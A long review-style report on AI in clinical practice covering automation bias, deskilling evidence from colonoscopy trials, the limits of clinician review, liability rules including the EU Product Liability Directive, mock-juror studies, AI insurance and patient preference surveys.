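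Clinicians don't follow wrong advice only when it comes from an AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. A hospital that replaced the AI with a human first reader would therefore still have to worry about the second reader following the first reader's mistakes.

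### Rejecting advice that is right

Clinicians also make the opposite mistake, automation neglect. The radiologists in the knee MRI study and the officers in the Kenyan clinics often set aside sound advice.

The trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians using it may be another case. Physicians with the model scored only two percentage points higher than those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that physicians asked poor questions, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. Sánchez notes that they didn't test any of these explanations.

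Experienced clinicians may resist wrong AI advice better partly because they are slower to accept any advice. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI than novices do, though the studies disagreed. Remedies that make clinicians more skeptical can have the same drawback. Suppose an AI is right in 95 of 100 cases, and a stern warning leads a doctor to reject one more of its five errors but also three more of its correct answers. The warning has reduced automation bias but made care worse. A useful remedy has to help clinicians tell good advice from bad, so tests of it need to include both.

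### Do clinicians lose skill?

The best-known evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, a camera inspection of the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that began using AI to spot polyps in late 2021. The AI was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The study compared the *adenoma detection rate* in unassisted examinations before and after the centers introduced AI. This rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

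The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made no real difference. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

Lost skill is only one possible explanation. The centers did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, nearly twice as many as before. Poland had suspended its national screening program in January 2022, and the centers used the free capacity to examine patients on their waiting lists. Doctors may have looked less carefully because they were busier, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study didn't record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel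 as they withdrew the camera, which could strongly affect how much they find.

The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a lower rate than the same doctors had without AI a few months earlier. The difference could be chance. But if the AI helps at all, a lower rate with it suggests something else had changed, such as the pace of work or the mix of patients. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination was also the same before and after.

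A Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, so the detection levels aren't comparable with the Polish ones.

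| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, while using it on other days | After giving up AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not studied |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not studied | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not studied | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more with AI, but once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse afterward than at the start. Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. The Polish doctors' situation is more relevant to a hospital that uses AI every day, because it resembles a day when the system goes down.

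The Norwegian result isn't conclusive either. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Ordinary learning could also have hidden a loss of skill, because about a year and a half passed between the inexperienced group's first and last phases. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after the software arrived. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a reassuring signal.

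Deskilling in colonoscopy is plausible but unproven, and the newer studies give some evidence against a large, lasting effect. They all concern one visual skill, and Sánchez, whose last search was in August 2026, found no direct evidence from any other field. It is still unknown whether doctors who get their diagnoses from a language model become worse at diagnosis.

### Where the next reviewers come from

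Even if experienced doctors keep their skills, their successors may never acquire them. Wu and colleagues point out that the tasks easiest to hand to AI are frequent, follow a set procedure and are easy to check, and that junior staff develop judgment by doing these same tasks. If AI takes them over, a hospital may have good reviewers for years and then find that their replacements can't tell a good output from a bad one, even though the oversight rules haven't changed.

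The evidence from colonoscopy that seems to contradict this comes from trainees who did every examination themselves, with software that pointed out possible polyps. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies. In a program where the AI clears low-risk scans, however, a trainee radiologist never sees those scans. She would see more cancers per hundred images, which might speed up some of her learning, but much less of the normal variation that she has to recognize as harmless.

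A single hospital also has little reason to solve the problem. Preserving routine work for trainees takes up its time now, while the benefit comes years later and may go to whichever hospital employs them by then. Professional bodies that set training standards are better placed to require a minimum number of cases read without AI.

### The case against the clinician as a failsafe

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *BMJ*, 2026) argues that patients can't depend on a reviewing clinician to keep AI safe. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them. This assumes that clinicians, many of whom are already short of time, can look after their patients while also reliably finding errors in complex software whose workings they can't see.

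In their example, a doctor examining a patient's thyroid by ultrasound sees a lump that looks like a harmless cyst, but the AI flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may undergo an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify why, reassure the patient, and possibly face blame if the AI turns out to be right. This problem arises even when the doctor is fully alert and may well be correct, because agreeing with the AI is easier and safer for her than disagreeing.

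A reviewer who sees one patient at a time also can't notice some kinds of failure. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, before anyone tested it independently. According to Sánchez, when researchers did so on 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor can see that one alert is wrong, but she can't see the patients for whom no alert appeared or work out an error rate from a handful of cases, so someone has to collect the results for the whole hospital.

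The argument against relying on clinician review is stronger than the argument against having it, since even an imperfect check can catch cancers, as the dermatologists' review did in Greater Manchester. But a hospital shouldn't approve an AI that would be unsafe by itself because it expects a busy clinician to catch the mistakes.

### Ways to make the check work better

Telling clinicians how far to trust each output has the most direct support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light, that averaged the assessments of three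 AI models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark score from that of the ratings, and a warning light is more useful when half of the recommendations are wrong, as in this trial, than when one in fifty is.

Other ways of displaying uncertainty have done worse. *Agentic Loafing* (Issa, Petani and Glavas, 2026) cites a study by Lee and Tok in which health professionals' accuracy fell from 71% to 66% when they relied on an AI that displayed ordinary numerical confidence scores. One possible reason is that an AI can give a wrong answer a high confidence score, whereas other models may disagree with that answer. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes software that tells radiologists how reliable the AI's reading of a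 mammogram is. It reached a sensitivity of 93%, and 94.6% of its negative results were correct. In ordinary screening, calling every woman healthy would be correct about 99.5% of the time, so the test images must have included an unusually large share of cancers. Neither figure measures whether radiologists were misled less often.

Explaining the AI's answers to clinicians also has a mixed record. *Human-AI Coevolution* summarizes a simulation in which six breast radiologists showed automation bias in 36.1% of the cases where the AI was deliberately wrong. Highlighting the parts of the image behind the AI's answer roughly halved that rate. But *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that when physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases with a language model, seeing its reasoning did not reduce the influence of its biased answers. A radiologist can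 check a highlighted spot at a glance, while checking a written argument takes much the same thinking as solving the case.

Many writers recommend that clinicians judge the case before they see the AI's answer. Sánchez lists this among the proposals whose effect on diagnosis nobody has evaluated, but the indirect evidence is discouraging. Clinicians answered first in all seven studies that Campagner and colleagues analyzed, and in four they then kept their first answers too often. Judging first probably replaces some automation bias with automation neglect. It also saves no time, since the clinician still does the whole task.

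Limiting how much people review is easy to justify but untested. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose that people check only the findings where an error would be most harmful, so that false alarms don't overwhelm them. They present a design without a trial, and they have ties to the company healthPrecision. The nearest evidence is Aubreville's finding that wrong advice did more damage under time pressure, which supports giving reviewers fewer cases and more time for each.

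A hospital that checks a random sample of cases to estimate the AI's error rate should have clinicians read them without seeing the AI's output, which could sway them. Such checks could also help keep reviewers alert. Wu and colleagues argue that reviewers need regular exposure to AI failures to stay skilled at checking, and a hospital could provide this by mixing in past cases that the AI is known to have got wrong. Airport X-ray software does something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into scans of passengers' bags. No clinical trial cited here has tested whether mixing in known errors makes doctors better at catching an AI's mistakes.

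*The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* recommends that physicians set aside time to practice without AI to protect their skills. But in the Polish study, doctors' detection rate in examinations without AI fell after AI was introduced, even though they still did nearly half of their examinations without it. If that fall was a real loss of skill, setting aside practice time may not be enough.

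Hospitals can measure whether skills are slipping across a department, but not in individual doctors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate as large as the one in the Polish study, from 28.4% to 22.4%, an audit would need about 800 unassisted colonoscopies from before the hospital adopted AI and 800 from after. A large department could collect that many within months, while a single doctor might need years.

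## Who is accountable when the AI gets it wrong?

A clinician who checks a good AI will miss some of its errors, and in most places the clinician or the clinician's employer still has to answer for them. Some people defend human review because it guarantees that somebody is responsible, but accountability covers several duties, and the clinician is often not the best one to carry them out. When an AI works alone, its developer or the hospital can pay for harm and fix the system. It is harder to decide who is to blame, and courts have barely begun to hear such cases.

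### Four meanings of accountability

After a mistake, a patient may want someone to explain the decision, take the blame, pay for the harm and make sure it doesn't happen again. The four parties involved differ in which of these they can do.

| | Explain the decision | Take the blame | Pay for the harm | Correct the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Can give reasons, which may not be the real ones | No | No, it owns nothing | Not reliably by itself |
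| Developer | Can explain how it built and tested the AI, but rarely why the AI missed one tumor | Yes, for careless design or a hidden flaw | Yes, through product liability, a contract or insurance | Yes, at every site at once |
| Hospital | Can explain why it chose the AI and how it monitored it | Yes, for careless adoption or monitoring | Yes | Locally, by changing a threshold or switching the AI off |
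| Clinician | Yes, for a decision he or she made | Yes, including professional discipline | Usually through an employer or insurer | Only by reporting errors |

Blame and payment often fall on different parties. An employer usually pays when its doctor is negligent, but *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* notes that a lawsuit still harms the doctor professionally and personally. The paper also notes that professional regulators can stop bad clinicians from practicing, while software developers face no comparable discipline. If developers also never pay damages, they have little financial reason to make their systems safer than the market demands.

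Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) write in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that clinicians often cope with a serious error by learning from it, which is harder when nobody can tell why the AI went wrong. They expect many clinicians to conclude only that the AI should not be trusted or used.

### One missed cancer, two arrangements

Suppose a 61-year-old man has a chest X-ray because of a cough. The image shows a small lung tumor, but the AI misses it and the hospital tells him the X-ray is normal. Fourteen months later, doctors discover lung cancer that has spread, and he decides to sue.

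In both the United States and Germany, a patient who claims negligence generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Causation is often hard to prove in cancer cases, because the patient has to show that an earlier diagnosis would have changed the outcome.

If the AI advised a radiologist, the radiologist looked at the X-ray, saw that the AI had marked nothing, and signed the report. The patient's simplest claim is negligence against the radiologist. It depends on whether a reasonably careful radiologist would have seen the tumor, which the patient's lawyer can argue using the image and an expert witness. If the hospital employs the radiologist, it is also liable under *vicarious liability*, which makes employers responsible for their employees' negligence at work. Lawton and colleagues, writing about England, explain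 that patients prefer this route because it requires less evidence than suing a company further up the supply chain and leads to a defendant who can pay.

The radiologist is still accountable if the AI wrongly reports a scan as clear. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, told hospitals in September 2026 that clinicians should always check an AI's results before making a clinical decision. It also thinks patients are far more likely to sue the NHS organization that treated them than the AI's developer.

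The man could also sue the hospital for its own negligence, for example if it never trained its staff to use the software or ignored reports that the software missed small tumors. A *product liability* claim against the developer would be the hardest, because he would have to identify a defect in the software and show that it contributed to the harm, even though a radiologist had also read the image. American courts have also disagreed about whether software sold without a device is a product.

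Developers can protect themselves by contract. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

If the AI worked alone, no radiologist opened the X-ray, so no clinician can have been negligent in reading it. The man might still have a claim against a doctor who ignored his cough for months. His claim against the hospital would now concern its decision to give the task to the AI. He would ask whether the hospital tested the software on its own patients, used it only as the regulator had authorized, and checked a random sample of the images the AI had cleared. A hospital that did all of this was probably not negligent, even though the AI missed his cancer.

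The developer would then become the main target, because it could no longer point to a doctor who made the final decision. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, a clinical review, offers a rule of thumb that the developer is liable for an autonomous tool that the hospital used correctly, and the clinician is liable for an assistive one. The rule is sensible, but it isn't settled law, and the man would still have to prove a defect. An AI that finds 90% of lung tumors misses one in ten even when it works as designed, and the developer can say it published that figure.

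A radiologist can't use the same defense, because a court can ask whether that one reading was careless. That question makes little sense for software. The man could therefore lose every claim, because the hospital was careful and the product met its specification. Replacing the clinician could leave some patients without compensation who would previously have had a good claim.

### The new European rules

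The European Union is about to make claims against developers easier. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and counts software as a product. It covers products that go on the market or into service from December 9, 2026. Under the directive, the man with the missed tumor would not have to show that anyone was careless, but he would still have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect harmed him.

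Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's instructions, any ability to keep learning after sale and, if it is meant to prevent harm, any failure to prevent that harm. If an AI misses a visible tumor, the patient's lawyer could argue that it failed in this way. The developer would reply that nobody is entitled to expect an AI that never misses. The directive leaves that dispute to the courts.

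Two rules make it easier for a patient to prove a claim. If the claim is plausible, the patient can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, or its link to the harm, if the patient shows that it is likely. The developer can try to rebut either presumption.

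The directive also limits how far developers can shift liability to clinicians. If a defective AI advised the radiologist, the radiologist's mistake doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient. A license term like the one in the Alabama case can't remove that liability either, although the hospital and the developer can still agree on how to share the cost. Whether the AI advises or acts alone will still matter, because a developer can argue that a tool whose instructions require a radiologist to read every image isn't defective just because it missed one tumor.

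Developers also stay liable for harm caused by a lack of safety updates to software they still control, which gives them a financial reason to fix it.

The directive mostly doesn't apply to hospitals. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), services generally don't count as products, so national negligence law still governs a hospital's care. But a hospital counts as a manufacturer if it builds an AI for its own use, or if it substantially modifies one without the developer's authority and puts it into service. Using a threshold setting that the developer supplied probably doesn't count as such a modification, but retraining the model without the developer's agreement could. Hospitals that adapt AI to their own patients, as good practice often requires, should agree with the developer beforehand which changes are authorized.

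Patients will get the new rights at different times. Software already on the market stays under the old rules, and The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) estimates that the two regimes will run side by side for about ten years. Each member state also has to write the directive into its own law. As of August 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known progress. Ireland had still not published a draft on December 4, although its government said it would meet the deadline. If a country is late, its patients generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

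National laws will also differ on some points. Germany keeps a defense for manufacturers who can show that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, while Finland doesn't allow it. The defense could matter a great deal for AI because its failures often surprise its makers.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so it will not fill the remaining gaps for now. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, while a leading center-right member thinks the existing AI Act is enough. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes how Italy has acted alone, with a decree in force since September 30, 2026 that lets people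 harmed by an AI demand evidence, benefit from a presumption of causation and sue the liability insurer directly.

In the UK, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI as products. According to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), the commission's final report is expected in late 2027, and the government will then decide whether to legislate.

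### Too little blame, or too much

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. People are normally responsible for what a machine does because they know how it behaves and can control it. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can fully predict what it will do, so Matthias thought it would be unjust to hold either responsible. He concluded that society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

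The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. This protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Lawton and colleagues apply the idea to medicine and warn that clinicians may become *liability sinks*, which absorb legal liability as a heat sink absorbs heat. They compare the clinician to the driver of a self-driving car. In many Tesla collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to react, yet in a country such as the UK the driver would probably be liable.

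Both descriptions can be right, because the gap is mainly about blame and the liability sink is mainly about who faces the lawsuit. The gap also looks smaller when payment is separated from blame. An employer pays for an employee's negligence without having done anything wrong, and the new European rules make a developer pay without fault. Blame doesn't always disappear either, since a developer that skipped testing or a hospital that ignored reports of missed tumors made an ordinary, foreseeable mistake. That leaves harm from an AI that everyone built and used with care. Like a rare but known side effect of a good drug, this harm may be nobody's fault, and the patient may still deserve an explanation and money.

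The liability sink is the more pressing problem today, because most clinical AI still advises a clinician. Lawton and colleagues suggest that, for a patient with diabetes, the AI could predict how each treatment would affect blood tests and the risk of a heart attack, and leave the choice to the doctor and patient. A doctor who understands a decision and actually makes it has less reason to resent being held accountable for it. This wouldn't help a radiologist who has to check a hundred scans the AI has cleared and has little to add to most of them.

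### How mock jurors judge a doctor who overrules an AI

So few lawsuits over clinical AI have reached a verdict that researchers study liability by asking members of the public to act as jurors in invented cases. A group led from Brown University has focused on radiology. In their main scenario, a radiologist misses a brain bleed and the patient sues. Participants read different versions of what the AI had found. The table combines results from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*.

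| Study | What the participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | No AI was involved | 56% |
| 2025 | The AI missed the bleeding too | 50% |
| 2025 | The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| 2025 | The AI found the bleeding, and the radiologist disagreed | Nearly 75% |
| Follow-up | The AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result | 75% |
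| Follow-up | The AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan before and after seeing the AI's result | 53% |

Jurors seem to judge a radiologist no more harshly for following an AI into a mistake, but much more harshly for overruling an AI that turns out to be right. This is a bad incentive because, as the earlier example showed, checking an AI's mammogram recalls is well worth a radiologist's time. Each recall the radiologist cancels overrules the AI, and if the patient turns out to have cancer, the case could end in court. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. He expects this to lead to extra tests and anxiety for patients. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe the same pressure on a doctor who doubts an AI's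 warning about a thyroid lump.

Reading the scan twice reduced the penalty, but Michael Bernstein, who led both studies, accepts that it increases reading time. Judging the scan before seeing the AI's result also encourages automation neglect, so the workflow that looks best to a jury may not be best for patients. Telling jurors the AI's error rates has neither drawback, and a hospital that has measured those rates locally could offer them as evidence.

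Similar experiments on treatment decisions also found that people favored following the AI's advice. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer surveyed American adults in March 2020 about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the woman then came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

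When the AI recommended the standard dose, doctors who accepted the advice scored 5.77 and those who rejected it scored 3.87. When it recommended the unusual dose, doctors who accepted the advice scored 5.09 and those who rejected it and gave standard care scored 4.55. Legal scholars had warned that the law would punish doctors for following unusual AI advice, but in this experiment going back to standard care didn't protect them.

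Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with Americans in 2023 and added German doctors and members of the German public. The doctors stood in for the medical experts whom German courts appoint, and whose opinions often decide malpractice cases. The pattern held but was weaker. Among Americans, the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice was 0.7 points, down from 1.9 in 2020. German doctors judged their fictional colleague more kindly overall and also preferred acceptance, rating it 6.03, against 5.31 for rejection.

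All of these participants read a short written case and knew that the patient had been harmed. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate together, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. None of the experiments tested an AI that decided alone, so they can't show whether jurors would judge a hospital more or less harshly if it had replaced the doctor with AI.

### Must a clinician decide so that somebody is accountable?

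People who oppose autonomous AI sometimes argue that a clinician must make every medical decision, because somebody must be accountable for it and a clinician who makes the decision can be. They argue that an AI can't be accountable because it can't suffer blame or pay compensation, and that its makers can't be accountable because they didn't foresee the particular decision.

An AI can't be accountable, at least for now, but people and companies can be accountable for what it does. A company can promise by contract to pay for harm that it didn't foresee, as insurers do. In clinical laboratories, machines already analyze blood samples and software releases many of the results without anyone looking at them, while a qualified director is responsible for the quality of the whole laboratory. Measuring potassium is much simpler than diagnosing cancer, but the example shows that someone can be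 responsible for a system without deciding each case.

The argument also holds only if a clinician who signs is accountable in a useful sense. A doctor who approves outputs without reading them can take the blame, but can't explain the decisions or correct the software. The signature gives patients someone to sue, which has some value, but the developer or the hospital could accept liability directly.

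A contract between a hospital and a developer settles who pays and can oblige the developer to investigate and fix errors, but it can't supply a person who knew the patient and can account for what happened. Some people hold that only a person can take responsibility for the outcome. A contract also works only if the developer will sign it. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, Tanner (2026) reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, describes "a standoff" between hospitals and the leading AI companies over who will be responsible for AI agents. For now, Anderson says, the health system is responsible when something goes wrong.

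In November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect physicians when an AI they used as intended injures a patient, and to require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance. It also wants hospitals and insurers held responsible when they make doctors use a product that causes harm. Doctors have an obvious interest in these changes, but the AMA is right that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand and prevent the risk. Applied fairly, that principle would make developers liable for flaws in their software, hospitals for poor thresholds and monitoring, and clinicians for ignoring information they had and the AI lacked.

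### Insuring an AI

Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in a Utah pilot, is the clearest example of a company taking on this responsibility. The company says its malpractice policy covers the AI (Fortune, 2026). Anderson sees this as a sign that technology companies may accept some of the liability. Insurance can also help prevent errors, since insurers often test an AI in simulations before covering it. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* describes this testing as a de facto audit.

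However, the policy had little to cover at first. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that a licensed practitioner still had to authorize every renewal and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Liability insurance also generally pays only when the insured party is legally liable. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether the company behind the AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

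Other insurers are reducing their coverage of AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms, published optional exclusions for harm from generative AI in general liability policies, and some insurers have written broader ones. The National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* gives an example in which an AI note-taker invents a critical detail, the doctor doesn't notice, and the patient dies after a wrong diagnosis. This is an ordinary malpractice claim, which the doctor's policy should cover unless it excludes AI. If software instead enters the invented detail into a prescription automatically and no person makes a mistake, it is uncertain whether the same policy pays. A hospital that lets AI replace a clinician on a task, rather than support one, should therefore have its insurer confirm in writing whether such errors are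 covered.

New insurance policies are starting to fill the gap, but their limits are low. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. That would be a lot for one doctor, but a single flawed update can harm patients at hundreds of hospitals at once. If each claim cost $500,000, a hypothetical figure, $50 million would compensate 100 patients. Doctors' mistakes are mostly independent of one another, so a malpractice insurer can predict roughly how many claims it will face each year. Predicting whether an AI will fail everywhere at the same time is much harder.

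### What the courts have not decided

Several questions from the missed tumor remain open:

- **Does a company whose AI decides alone owe the patient what a doctor owes?** Mello said in June 2026 that courts had not worked this out, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that American courts are concluding that AI companies bear responsibility for what their systems do. His remark was about AI in general, so it is only a hint of how a medical case would go.
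- **What standard should a court apply to the AI?** It could compare the AI with a reasonable clinician or with a reasonable AI. Lawton and colleagues note that a developer who asks for the lower standard would be admitting that its product is worse than a doctor.
- **Is a miss that falls within the AI's published error rate a defect?** No court can have ruled on this under the new European directive, because it doesn't apply yet.

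Courts may take years to settle who is accountable. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites a study of malpractice lawsuits in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The first lawsuits came more than ten years after the introduction of ultrasound, eight years after CT scanning and four years after MRI. Many claims will also settle privately, which compensates the patient but leaves no ruling for later patients to rely on.

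## What do patients prefer, and what if the alternative is a long wait or no care?

In studies of patient preferences, most people want a clinician to take part in decisions about their case, and many would accept AI alone only if it meant better or much faster care. These studies usually assume that a clinician is available, but people who wait months for a specialist or never see one may have to choose between an AI and no care. Limited evidence from clinics suggests that people accept an AI more readily there than in surveys.

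### What people say

*Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, a 2025 review, found nine studies that compared care from AI alone, a physician alone and a physician using AI. Most patients preferred a physician using AI. In one study, 166 of 199 patients (83%) chose AI-assisted screening over both alternatives. In six of the nine studies, some patients would rely on AI alone, particularly if it was more accurate.

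Patients' stated preferences depend on what they are asked. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025), 62% of 12,652 patients felt positive about facilities that use AI to assist in diagnosis, wording that implies a doctor stays involved. The share was 80% among patients who called themselves AI experts and 46% among those who said they knew nothing about AI.

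Patients are less favorable when asked about removing the doctor. Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, cite a Dutch survey in which more than three-quarters of respondents said that AI in breast screening needs a human check, and an Italian one in which 94% said a radiologist should always report on the mammogram. Dutch women were more divided about letting AI sort the scans, with 42% against and 32% in favor. Ten Danish patients interviewed for *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* said they would share their data with an AI that supported their general practitioner but not with one that replaced the practitioner.

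To find out why people draw the line there, Frost, Aquino and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, held eight online discussion groups with 47 Australians and showed them a video about an AI symptom checker. Most participants said they "somewhat" supported AI in health care, and several who had begun with stronger views, for or against, moved toward that position. They supported it on three conditions:

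- AI should fix real problems in the health system, such as high costs and poor access in remote areas, and patients should be the ones who benefit.
- Someone should control it so that it doesn't harm patients.
- It should give patients more information about their own health.

They also said an AI should not make decisions about a person's health or replace contact with a doctor. Most pictured it as an extra test or a second opinion in a clinic. One participant described a surgeon who refused to operate because the hospital insisted on a cheaper part that would have caused the patient problems, and asked what a machine would have done. The groups met in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and 89% of the participants had a degree, so the study can't show how many people would want the same limits today.

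Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026. Each person considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and said how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (everything), travel scored highest at 2.40, and mental health and emotional support scored lowest at 1.51. For mental health tasks, 32% of answers were "none" and 10% were "everything". People were about as willing to give an AI physical health tasks (1.95) as workplace tasks (1.96) or creative work (1.93).

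People also described in their own words how they wanted the AI to work. In 92% of the answers about emotional distress, they asked it to help or to work alongside them. In 77% of the answers about scheduling appointments, they asked it to do the job itself, though one person wanted it to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Everyone in this sample had used AI before, and 62% felt positive about it, so the general public would probably hand over less to AI.

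### What would make up for losing the clinician

In an attitude survey, people can ask for a doctor, high accuracy and a quick result all at once, but a *discrete choice experiment* makes them trade one for another. Researchers describe two versions of a service that differ in features such as accuracy, waiting time, cost and who makes the decision, and ask which one the person would choose. After hundreds of people have answered several such questions, the researchers use a statistical model to estimate how much each feature adds to or subtracts from the service's appeal.

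Pearce and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with 802 Australians aged 40 to 74. Each answered ten questions about hypothetical breast screening programs, which differed in the AI's role, accuracy and owner, whose data it was trained on, privacy, and how long results took. Each extra day of waiting lowered a program's appeal by 0.030, and each additional 1% of radiologists that the AI surpassed in accuracy raised it by 0.022.

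The loss of appeal from removing a radiologist is measured against having two specialists who both see the AI's results. Dividing that loss by 0.030 gives the number of days that would make up for it, and dividing it by 0.022 gives the number of accuracy steps that would do the same.

| Who reads the mammogram | Loss of appeal | Days faster to make up for it | Accuracy steps to make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
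| One specialist and one AI | 0.300 | 10 | 14 |
| AI clears very low-risk scans, specialists read the rest | 0.628 | 21 | 29 |
| AI alone | 1.153 | 39 | 52 |

Australian women wait about 14 days for a result, so faster results could make up for replacing one radiologist but not for replacing both, which would require results 39 days sooner. Greater accuracy couldn't make up for replacing both either, because the AIs in the experiment ranged only from outperforming 75% of radiologists to outperforming all of them. Even the best accuracy and a two-day wait together would add 0.91 to the appeal of the least accurate AI with a two-week wait, less than the 1.153 lost by removing both radiologists.

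A program whose AI belonged to an international company rather than the Australian health department lost 0.840, equivalent to 28 days of waiting. That is nearly three-quarters of the loss from removing both radiologists.

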